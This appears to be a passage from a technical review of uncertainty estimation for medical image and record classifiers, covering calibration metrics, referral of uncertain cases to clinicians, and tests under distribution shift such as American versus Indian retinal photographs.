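Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that expected entropy and mutual information mostly rise and fall together. They tested twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions, including dropout, SWAG, Laplace fits and ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all the methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A hospital that used one estimate to decide which patients need new photographs and the other to decide which need an expert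 would largely select the same patients for both.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation doesn't prove failure. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, good estimates of the two uncertainties have to be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. But they calculated it from disagreement among human annotators, which is itself a noisy measure, so the true figure could be higher.

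De Jong and colleagues therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, and they shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should affect only aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information changed with the amount of data and was almost uncorrelated with the errors caused by shuffled labels (0.015). Expected entropy should not have depended on the amount of data, but its correlation with the errors caused by cutting the training set had an absolute value of 0.95. On CIFAR-10, expected entropy rose as the training set grew, which may be the same effect that MacRae and colleagues saw in their patients.

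The encouraging result for mutual information may not carry over to most clinical image classifiers, because they start from pretrained networks. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, mutual information was tiny and its correlation with the errors caused by shuffled labels was 0.985, compared with 0.31 for networks trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which may explain part of the disagreement. These tests measure averages over a whole data set, so even a good result doesn't show that the split is right for an individual patient. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the separated estimates "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box".

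The best method is also unsettled. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reported that flipout produced no epistemic uncertainty and that ensembles separated the two parts best. In de Jong and colleagues' tests on four smaller data sets, flipout had the lowest average error, ahead of ensembles.

A study of medical images gives the split some support. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods to outline structures in lung CT scans, MRI scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina. If the split works, mutual information should be better at detecting altered or unfamiliar images, and expected entropy should better match disagreement among the doctors who drew the outlines. This was true of most combinations, and ensembles did particularly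 well. With the other methods, however, how well a model detected unfamiliar images also depended on how it represented aleatoric uncertainty, which shouldn't matter if the parts are separate.

Even when a method separates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty well, the estimate that better identifies mistakes can differ between datasets. Xu and Fan's method estimates both with an add-on to a trained network instead of weight samples. On GLV2, a medical image collection, the aleatoric estimate was better at identifying misclassified images (an AUC of 87% against 77%). On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, the epistemic estimate was better (86% against 77%). A developer therefore has to compare the two estimates on data from local patients.

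### Which data would reduce the uncertainty

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can conflict with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of the child, suppose a certain shadow in children always means pneumonia or never does, with even odds, and adult films carry no information about which. The ideal mutual information for a child with that shadow is 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit after a million adult films. One film of another child with the shadow and a known diagnosis would reduce it to zero. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic as measured by mutual information, even though more data of the usual kind never reduces it.

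Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce. Defining epistemic uncertainty by "more relevant data" avoids the contradiction but requires working out which data are relevant. A high estimate of epistemic uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that a hospital should collect data from more of its usual patients. Young also proves that members of an ensemble trained across many data sets can converge on the same prediction while the real uncertainty remains, so a low estimate isn't conclusive either.

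In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two categories are too few for everything researchers want from them. In their view, mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and can be a very poor one. They would start from the decision and its loss function, and measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This measure is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic loss used in training.

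The same reasoning applies to a decision about treatment. Suppose that treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one each carry a loss of 1. For both patient A and patient B, the best action now has an expected loss of 0.50. If the clinician could learn which of the five sampled risks was right, the expected loss would fall by 0.34 for patient B and by 0.01 for patient A, so patient B is the one worth investigating. If failing to treat a sick patient instead carries a loss of 10, treatment is better for any risk above 9%. Learning the right risk would then not reduce the expected loss for patient A, and would reduce it by only 0.09 for patient B, since four of patient B's five sampled risks are above that threshold. Changing the losses therefore changes the benefit of learning the right risk, but it does not change the mutual information.

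## Checking calibration and setting a referral threshold

A hospital that lets a classifier decide some cases needs to know whether the outcome occurs in about 20% of patients given a predicted risk of 20%, and whether the classifier is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. A developer can check both on patients left out of training. Sending the most uncertain cases to a clinician usually raises accuracy on the rest. But if each type of error carries a fixed penalty and the clinician is equally good at every kind of case, the best referral rule depends only on a patient's predicted risk averaged over the network's possible weights. Knowing how much the prediction varies across those weights doesn't improve the rule.

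The developer needs two held-out groups: a validation group for fitting corrections and choosing the threshold, and a test group, used once, for measuring the result. All the images from one person belong in the same group.

### Reliability diagrams

To draw a reliability diagram, the developer sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. The diagram plots the share of patients in each bin who had the disease against the bin's average prediction. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below it means the classifier overestimates the risk for patients in that bin.

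Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a version of the calibration plot that shows the share of correct classifications against confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its predicted class. This version can hide errors in the predicted risks. Suppose a classifier predicts a 10% risk of disease for 100 patients and a 90% risk for another 100, and 20 patients in the first group and all 100 in the second have the disease. Confidence is 90% for every patient and 180 of the 200 classifications are correct, so calibration looks perfect. Yet the classifier underestimates the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups.

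Guo and colleagues found that newer image networks were overconfident, although a 2005 study had found older ones well calibrated. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, further training can still lower the cross-entropy by making the network more confident. Grefsrud and colleagues cite later work that found reasonably good calibration, so a developer can't assume that a network is overconfident or that it is well calibrated.

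### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of patients in bin $b$. Suppose 800 patients have an average predicted risk of 5% and 6% of them are sick, while 200 have an average predicted risk of 60% and 40% of them are sick. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.048. That looks small, but the classifier overestimates the risk by half for one patient in five, and the ECE doesn't show whether the error is upwards or downwards.

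The result also depends on the number and placement of the bins (*V-ECE*, 2026). Wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions (*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, 2026). For example, if patients with predictions of 5% and 15% all have a true risk of 10%, a bin from 0 to 20% can show no error.

Narrow bins contain few patients, so chance alone produces a gap between predicted and observed risk. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of the measure is biased, and that the bias fades only when there are few bins relative to cases. With 85 test patients in ten equal bins and risks near 20%, a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically have an ECE of about 0.11. MacRae and colleagues tested their tumour models on 85 patients, so a large part of the calibration error they reported could be noise.

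A classifier that gives every patient the overall frequency of the disease has a true calibration error of zero, although it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and this failure to distinguish patients. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. A risk of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the patient is sick and 0.81 if not, and on average the true risks give the lowest score. For each patient, the score of the averaged risk equals the average score of the weight samples minus the squared spread of their predicted risks, so it is never worse than the samples' average score.

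When a disease is rare, a classifier can get a low Brier score without distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. If 1% of patients are sick, predicting a 1% risk for everyone gives a score of 0.0099. A developer should therefore report how far the classifier improves on that baseline. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends four essentials, which do not include ECE: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease.

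The developer should repeat the checks by sex, age group, hospital and type of equipment. A classifier that gives everyone a risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated in a population with equal numbers of men and women, even if the true risk is 10% for men and 30% for women. Estimates from small subgroups are rough, however. With 50 patients and a true risk of 20%, the observed frequency can be 11 points too high or too low by chance.

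### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, mentioned earlier, corrects overconfidence without retraining by dividing every patient's score $z$ by the same constant $T$:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z/T)$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the validation patients. With a $T$ of 1.5, a score of 3 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.88. This temperature acts on a trained network's scores, whereas the temperature of a cold posterior changes the distribution over the weights.

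Temperature scaling can't correct predicted risks that are consistently too high, because a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. In the earlier example of reweighting a rare disease, the classifier reported 50% for patients whose risk was 10%. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues also describe, can fix this because it adds a constant to the score as well as multiplying it. Here the constant would be about −2.2.

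With two diagnoses and one network, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the patients by risk or by entropy. It therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, and a hospital that refers the most uncertain 20% still refers the same people. In a Bayesian network, the order can change if the developer divides each weight sample's score by the temperature $T$ before averaging the risks. Suppose two weight samples give one patient scores of 6 and −1, and both give another patient 0.6. The average risks are 0.63 for the first patient and 0.65 for the second, but with a $T$ of 2 they become 0.67 and 0.57.

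### The referral curve

To test referral, the developer sorts the held-out cases by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain and measures performance on the rest. For example, suppose 1,000 cases are split into five blocks of 200, from least to most uncertain, and the classifier makes 2, 4, 10, 24 and 60 errors in them. In the last column of the table, each remaining error counts as 1 and each referral as 0.1, on the assumption that the clinician is always right.

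| Share referred | Cases kept | Errors among them | Accuracy (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 20% | 800 | 40 | 95.0 | 60 |
| 40% | 600 | 16 | 97.3 | 56 |
| 60% | 400 | 6 | 98.5 | 66 |
| 80% | 200 | 2 | 99.0 | 82 |

Random referral would leave accuracy on the remaining cases at about 90%, so the rise shows that the uncertainty helps to find errors. Accuracy alone can't set the threshold, because it keeps rising as the hospital refers more cases. Since a referral costs a tenth as much as an error, a block is worth referring when the classifier is wrong on more than 10% of its cases. The error rate is 12% in the fourth block but only 5% in the third, so the best choice is to refer 40% of cases.

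The best referral rate changes if the clinician also makes mistakes. If the clinician is wrong on 10% of referred cases, the total cost is 80 when the hospital refers 20% of cases and 96 when it refers 40%, so it should stop at 20%. Accuracy on the kept cases is the same whether or not the clinician makes mistakes, because it excludes the referred cases.

Once the developer has chosen what share of cases to refer, the threshold is the uncertainty value that separates the kept cases from the referred ones. With a fixed threshold, the number of people referred will vary from week to week. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) suggests using a priority list instead, so that the hospital reviews as many of the most uncertain cases as its staff can manage.

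These percentages have sampling error. The 95% confidence interval is about 93.5% to 96.5% when the hospital refers 20% of cases, and 96.0% to 98.6% when it refers 40%. At the far end of the curve, two errors in 200 cases are compatible with a true error rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. With only 100 test cases and the same error rates, the interval at 20% referral would be about plus or minus five percentage points.

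*Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Mobiny, Singh and Van Nguyen, 2019) proposes several measures for setting the threshold. One is uncertainty accuracy, the share of cases in which the classifier is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. In the example above, it is 90% with no referrals, 82% with 20% of cases referred and 67% with 40% referred, so a threshold chosen by this measure would refer nobody. The measure gives unnecessary referrals and undetected errors equal weight, so referring a case raises the score only if the classifier is more likely wrong than right. The paper also reports that a team of classifier and physicians reached 90% accuracy on skin lesions with 35% of cases referred, compared with 83.6% for the Bayesian classifier alone.

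### Missed disease behind high accuracy

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients are sick. The hospital refers 200 patients, including 15 of the sick, and the classifier decides the other 800. It finds 5 of the remaining 35 sick patients, misses 30 and raises 10 false alarms. With 40 errors, its accuracy is 95%, even though it misses 86% of the sick patients in this group. Calling all 800 healthy would be slightly more accurate, at 95.6%. For a rare disease, the developer should therefore plot the number of sick patients missed alongside the accuracy.

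The AUC can also mislead because it may fall when the most uncertain cases are referred. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained networks to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. Their main network had an average AUC of 73.9% and an ECE of only 2%. But when they referred patients by entropy and averaged the AUC over all referral rates, it fell to 70.5%. Temperature scaling left that figure unchanged, as expected if it preserves the order of the patients. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the figure to 76.4% but also raised the ECE to 4.9%.

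Lechuga López and colleagues blame severe miscalibration among patients who have the rarer conditions. But their measure, as they describe it, groups patients by true diagnosis, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier can score badly on it. If every patient has a 10% risk and the classifier reports 10%, the patients who turn out to be sick have a predicted risk of 10% and an observed disease frequency of 100%.

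The falling AUC doesn't prove miscalibration either. For example, a classifier that reports risk exactly for three equal groups of patients, with true risks of 1%, 10% and 40%, has an AUC of 81%. Referral by entropy removes the 40% group first, because 40% is closest to 50%, and the AUC on the rest falls to 72%. The remaining patients are harder to tell apart, but the classifier is as reliable as before. The study still shows that a low overall ECE doesn't guarantee a rising referral curve.

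### Referral on retinal photographs

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large-scale test of referral in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained two dropout networks on the public retinopathy collection described earlier, one to detect mild disease or worse and the other to detect moderate disease or worse. They tested both on 53,576 further photographs and on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs. The table gives the AUC in percent after they referred the photographs with the widest spread.

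| Test photographs | Disease | None referred | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection | Mild or worse | 88.9 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Main collection | Moderate or worse | 92.7 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 95.6 |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 95.5 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |

For mild disease in the main collection, referring 20% of the photographs raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to 90%. The referred photographs therefore contained roughly 40% of the errors, compared with 60% in the invented example. The spread is clearly informative, but most of the errors were in photographs that were not referred.

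Many of the referred photographs were ambiguous. Among those with a spread above 0.2, nearly 20% came from patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the others. The most uncertain photographs also tended to be near the boundary between healthy and diseased. Specialists may find these photographs difficult too, but the study didn't test this.

Leibig and colleagues also switched dropout off and referred photographs by the entropy of the single prediction. For mild disease, this did worse than random referral until they had referred about 30% of the photographs. They blame miscalibration and conclude that the task needs Bayesian methods. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change how entropy ranks the photographs. The entropy of the averaged prediction worked about as well as the spread. The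 benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over weight samples, and a hospital could have got most of it by storing only the averaged prediction.

Filos and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine training runs per method, using entropy throughout. Their ordinary and dropout networks had the same trained weights and differed only in whether dropout stayed on for predictions. Averaging 100 dropout predictions gave better referral than the single prediction, and an ensemble of dropout networks did best. (Dropout alone did less well on photographs from a different population, a problem that the next section takes up.)

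### Training uncertainty to match errors

In *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) try to improve the uncertainty estimates during training. They measure uncertainty by predictive entropy. A prediction's confidence limits its entropy but doesn't fully determine it. With three classes and a confidence of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 nats if one other class gets all the remaining probability and 0.95 nats if the other two share it equally.

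They add a penalty to variational training that treats four kinds of prediction differently:

- If a prediction is correct and its confidence is above 0.9, the penalty pushes its entropy towards the lower limit.
- If it is correct but less confident, the penalty raises its confidence towards 0.9.
- If it is wrong and its confidence is above 0.9, the penalty lowers the confidence towards 0.9.
- If it is wrong and less confident, the penalty pushes its entropy towards the upper limit.

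With only two diagnoses the two limits coincide, so only the confidence terms have any effect.

The main test used chest films from patients with Covid-19, other pneumonia or no finding. The penalty raised accuracy from 95% to 97% and widened the gap in average entropy between wrong and correct predictions from 0.26 to 0.45 nats. A dropout network reached 93% accuracy and a gap of 0.34 nats. Xu and colleagues report that uncertainty accuracy, under another name, rose from 0.43 to 0.90, but labelling every prediction certain would have scored 0.97. Each result comes from one random seed. The three classes also came from different image collections, so the network may have learned to recognise the collection as well as the disease.

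The retinal results are less favourable. With a quarter of the training photographs, the penalty raised accuracy from 70% to 76%, but it lowered the average entropy of wrong predictions from 1.20 to 0.82 nats. The entropy gap between wrong and correct predictions narrowed in all four versions of this experiment. A network trained on about 700 photographs should be less certain than one trained on 2,900, and the penalty reduced that difference, though Xu and colleagues regard low, stable entropy with little data as a strength.

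They then rescale the finished network with two temperatures, one for confident predictions and one for the rest, chosen to bring entropy close to its target rather than to fit observed frequencies. On the chest films, this widened the entropy gap between right and wrong predictions to 0.51 nats but raised the ECE from 0.56% to 1.00%, while ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.39%. On skin lesions, the two temperatures lowered the ECE from 9.3% to 7.5%. A developer using this method should redraw the reliability diagram afterwards, because a wider entropy gap doesn't make the predicted risks correct.

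### Why the average risk is often enough

Suppose that missing a sick patient does 9 units of harm and treating a healthy one does 1. For a patient with risk $p$, the expected harm is $9p$ without treatment and $1-p$ with it. Treatment is better when $9p > 1-p$, so the threshold is a risk of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues use this threshold in a clinical example about choosing between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour. Clinicians they cite put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%.

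If a patient's risk is uncertain, the expected loss is $9\bar p$ for withholding treatment and $1-\bar p$ for treating, where $\bar p$ is the average risk over weight samples. Suppose five weight samples all give one patient a risk of 0.12, while another patient has four samples of 0.02 and one of 0.52. Both average 0.12, so the expected loss for each patient is 0.88 with treatment and 1.08 without it. The hospital should treat both, although four of the second patient's five samples are below the threshold of 0.1.

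Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, derive the same rule and test whether using the average risk improves decisions. They fitted logistic regressions for death within 30 days of a heart attack to samples of 250 to 1,000 patients, and tested them on the rest of a trial of 40,830. Decisions based on the average risk were better than decisions based on a single set of coefficients in nearly every comparison. With 250 patients, one standard prior and a treatment threshold of 2%, averaging helped about as much as 77 extra patients would have. The gain shrank as the samples grew. These models have seven predictors, so the size of the gain may not carry over to image networks.

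The same reasoning applies to referral. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.3 and the expert is always right. Referral then has a lower expected loss than the classifier's best decision whenever both $9\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$ are above 0.3, so the hospital should refer patients with average risks between 3.3% and 70%. An expert who misses a fixed share of the sick and wrongly treats a fixed share of the healthy adds an expected loss that also depends only on $\bar p$. This narrows the range, but the spread still has no effect.

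Entropy can give the wrong order even though it depends only on the average risk:

| Average risk | Best decision without referral | Expected cost | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Don't treat | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | Either | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | Treat | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Treat | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Referral helps most for patients with a predicted risk of 0.10, but ranking by entropy puts patients at 0.50 first and gives those at 0.10 and 0.90 the same priority. When different errors have unequal costs, the hospital should rank patients by expected cost instead.

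Accuracy has a similar fault. It rewards calling a patient with a 30% risk healthy, even if treatment is right above 10%. Net benefit avoids this by subtracting false alarms at the rate the threshold implies:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $z$ is the treatment threshold. If a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 0.1, and 40 of the 200 are sick, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160/9, or about 0.022. That is equivalent to finding 22 sick patients per thousand with no false alarms. Treating nobody gives zero, and treating everyone gives −0.056 if 50 of the 1,000 are sick.

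### When the spread should affect the decision

As the example of patient B showed, a wide spread matters if more information could reveal which of the sampled risks is right. For the patient with samples of 0.02 and 0.52, a previous film that revealed this would lower the expected cost from 0.88 to 0.24. But the value of a biopsy that is equally accurate in everyone still depends only on the average risk.

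*Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2021) applies this idea to a whole model. With data from 1,000 heart-attack patients and a treatment threshold of 2%, it estimates that the model added 0.0006 to the net benefit, while the correct risks would have added 0.0011. The difference, due to uncertainty about the model, is equivalent to losing 5 true positives per 10,000 patients. A hospital can weigh this loss against the cost of collecting more data.

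The spread also matters if the expert is better at some kinds of case than others. Suppose a wide spread usually indicates an uncommon but recognisable condition, for which expert errors have an expected loss of 0.1. A narrow spread around the same average risk indicates a film that experts also find ambiguous, with an expected loss of 0.8. Adding 0.3 for the review gives totals of 0.4 and 1.1. If two patients both have an average risk of 0.12, the hospital should refer the one with the wide spread and treat the other without referral. To use such a rule, the developer needs data on the experts' errors, which most referral studies don't collect.

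Finally, the average risk may be wrong for patients with a wide spread. A developer can check this by drawing separate reliability diagrams for patients with wide and narrow spreads. If both follow the diagonal, the hospital can base treatment decisions on the average alone. If 30% of patients with an average risk of 12% and a wide spread turn out to be sick, the developer should correct their risks or have them referred. This check works only for the kinds of patient in the held-out group.

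## Testing on patients and equipment unlike the training data

The checks in the last section used held-out patients from the same source as the training data. A hospital that installs a classifier usually has different patients, different equipment or both, and uncertainty estimates often fail under those conditions. In the best-known clinical test, networks trained on retinal photographs from the United States still ranked Indian patients well by risk, but for most of the networks, the uncertainty estimates no longer identified which predictions were likely to be wrong.

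### Building the tests

A developer rarely has data from every future hospital, but can imitate many of the likely changes with existing records.

| Change | How to imitate it |
|---|---|
| Hospital or country | Train on one site's patients and test on another's |
| Equipment | Keep every image from one make of scanner out of training |
| Severity | Train without the most advanced cases, then test on them |
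| Patient group | Keep out one age group, sex, ethnic group or diagnosis |
| Corrupted entries | Multiply one value by 10 or 1,000 in otherwise normal records |

Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, link such tests to events in a hospital. Leaving patients with one diagnosis out of the training data imitates the arrival of a new disease. Leaving out emergency admissions imitates a change in who gets sent to intensive care, and multiplying a recorded value imitates a faulty sensor or a typing error. After training without a group, they mix its patients with ordinary test patients and rank them all by uncertainty. The detection AUC is the chance that a random patient from the left-out group has a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary test patient. An AUC below 50% means the classifier tends to be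 more certain about the left-out group.

The detection AUC doesn't measure how good the predictions are, so the developer also needs the unfamiliar patients' outcomes to redraw the reliability diagram and the referral curve. That takes a fair number of patients. If a hospital labels 500 local scans and refers 70% of them, 150 remain, and an observed error rate of 12% among those is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 18%.

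### From American to Indian retinal photographs

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, built a set of tests called RETINA from two public collections. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 American photographs to detect moderate retinopathy or worse, then tested them on 42,670 more American photographs and 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs came from different cameras and had more blur and poor lighting. They trained each method six times and chose settings by AUC on American validation photographs. They measured uncertainty as predictive entropy, using five weight samples per network.

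Band and colleagues modified the standard mean-field networks by reducing the weight of the divergence term and centring the prior on the fitted means, so that the penalty applied only to the widths of the bell curves. The table gives the AUC in percent after the most uncertain photographs are referred.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
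|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Mean-field variational | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Three mean-field networks | 85.4 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Before any cases were referred, every method did better on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Britain's National Health Service asks for at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity from automated retinopathy screening. Nearly every method met that standard on the Indian photographs, but only the dropout networks met it on the American ones. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the networks generalized well.

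Referring uncertain cases raised the AUC of every method in the table on the American photographs. On the Indian photographs, referring the most uncertain 70% cut dropout's AUC from 94.0% to 65.3% and left the ordinary network's close to chance. Only mean-field variational inference, the weakest method in the table on the American photographs, maintained its performance. In an earlier comparison using a much smaller network, Filos and colleagues also found that dropout was weaker on a new population.

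### Confident mistakes and a changed case mix

Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods referral was no better than choosing photographs at random, which slightly understates its effect on accuracy. When dropout referred 70% of the Indian photographs, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.2%. It misclassified about 104 of the 879 photographs it kept, compared with 116 expected in a random 879. The same referral cut the error rate on the American photographs from 9.1% to 1.9%, so very little of the benefit carried over to the Indian photographs.

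Accuracy may have risen while the AUC collapsed because the network confidently missed disease in a mostly healthy set of photographs. Suppose that 17% of the photographs left after referral show disease, and that the network confidently detects 30% of the diseased photographs, confidently calls the other 70% healthy, and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 88%. If the missed photographs score no higher than the healthy ones, its AUC is only 65%, because most of the diseased photographs rank no better than chance. These invented numbers reproduce dropout's two results almost exactly. Other combinations would too, but in most of them the network also confidently misses disease.

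The cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors most, supports this reading. Averaged over all referral rates, referral lowered dropout's cross-entropy from 0.29 to 0.19 on the American photographs but raised it from 1.07 to 1.87 on the Indian ones. So the Indian photographs that dropout kept included its worst mistakes. The same happened with mean-field inference, whose cross-entropy rose from 1.26 to 1.92. Its better AUC doesn't mean that a clinic could safely leave its most confident predictions unchecked.

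The mix of cases also matters, because referral can lower the AUC by removing the clearest cases, as an earlier example showed. The two countries' collections contain different proportions of each grade of disease. To check whether this caused the failure, Band and colleagues resampled the Indian photographs to match the American proportions. Referral then worked slightly better, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on American photographs.

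That rules out the overall case mix as the main cause. The retained photographs still aren't comparable across methods, because each method keeps a different 30%, with its own share of disease. Alongside the AUC, a developer should therefore report how many patients with disease remain after referral and how many of them the classifier misses.

None of the methods identified the Indian photographs as unfamiliar, either. The detection AUC was 37.6% for dropout and for the ordinary network, 41.7% for the ensemble and 51.2% for mean-field inference. The advantage of mean-field inference was that its predictions didn't become more certain on these photographs.

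### Disease more severe than in training

In a second test, Band and colleagues trained networks on American photographs showing moderate disease at most, then tested them on 3,524 photographs showing the two most advanced grades. Because all the test photographs show disease, accuracy is the share correctly identified as diseased. Accuracy was 86.4% with dropout, 74.4% with the ordinary network, 74.5% with an ensemble and 71.5% with mean-field inference. When the most uncertain half of the photographs was referred, these figures rose to 99.5%, 93.2%, 89.8% and 86.7%, respectively.

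Dropout had failed on the Indian photographs but was the best method here, and mean-field inference was no better than an ordinary network. Testing a method on one kind of shift therefore doesn't replace testing it on others.

The ordinary network missed a quarter of the patients whose sight was most at risk, even though the signs of severe disease are mostly stronger versions of the moderate ones. Band and colleagues nonetheless describe the networks as generalising reasonably well. The referral figures are also too favourable, because they come from ranking the severe photographs only against each other. A clinic doesn't know in advance which photographs are severe, so it has to use one threshold for everybody. Dropout was usually more certain about severe photographs than about the others (a detection AUC of 34.9%), so a threshold that refers half of all patients would probably refer fewer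 than half of the severe cases.

That extra certainty is mostly justified, since advanced disease is easier to see. A method can also flag unfamiliar cases well but diagnose them poorly. An ensemble of radial networks had the highest AUC for flagging the severe photographs as unfamiliar, 79.7%, but detected only 54.4% of the diseased cases.

### Settings that change the result

Band and colleagues repeated the Indian test, this time using 733 labelled Indian photographs to help choose each method's settings. The networks still trained only on American photographs. Averaged over all referral rates, dropout's AUC on the Indian test photographs rose from 79.7% to 86.1%, and that of a function-space method rose from 83.7% to 90.5%. Mean-field inference's AUC fell from 88.7% to 84.3%, though the lower figure varied a lot between training runs. Its success in the main test may have been partly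 due to a lucky choice of settings.

Image preparation also affected performance. The software subtracts the local average colour from each photograph, and one constant sets the size of the area it averages over. Changing this constant from 30 to 20 raised the ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%. A hospital that uses the same network but prepares images slightly differently from the developer could see a similar rise or fall in AUC.

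A few hundred labelled local images therefore seem a good investment even for a hospital that will never retrain the classifier.

### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested detection on intensive-care records. Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. The 588 inputs were six statistics over seven time windows for each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose. The table shows the AUC for predicting death, in percent.

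| Method | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary network | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| Ensemble | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 62.8 | 61.1 |

The first detection test multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and was repeated with a hundred inputs. For most methods, detection got worse as the values became more extreme, when it should have become easier, and the detection AUC fell well below 50%. This fits Hein and colleagues' earlier result on ReLU networks. The exceptions included Bayes by Backprop and an ensemble whose members each stay close to a different random draw from the prior.

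They then kept whole groups of patients out of training. The groups covered sex, ethnicity, planned and emergency admissions, and diagnoses such as kidney failure and epilepsy. Almost every method was close to chance at identifying patients from the missing group. Newborns were the only group that models could detect. Detecting them was useful because most models predicted newborn deaths worse than chance, with AUCs of 34% to 38%.

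How much harm a missed group does varies a great deal. Networks that had never met a planned admission still predicted deaths among these patients with an AUC of about 88%, so a warning would have been a false alarm. Networks that had never met an emergency admission reached only about 74% on emergencies, and their uncertainty barely registered the difference. (Emergencies make up 87% of the data, so these networks also had far fewer patients to learn from.)

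Ulmer and colleagues attribute the failures to how a classifier divides the space of possible records. Each region it assigns to a diagnosis can extend indefinitely beyond the training data, and the classifier remains confident there. Averaging several classifiers with slightly different boundaries widens the area of uncertainty near the boundary, but the averaged prediction remains confident across most of the space that contains no training patients.

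### Why Bayes by Backprop scored 0.63

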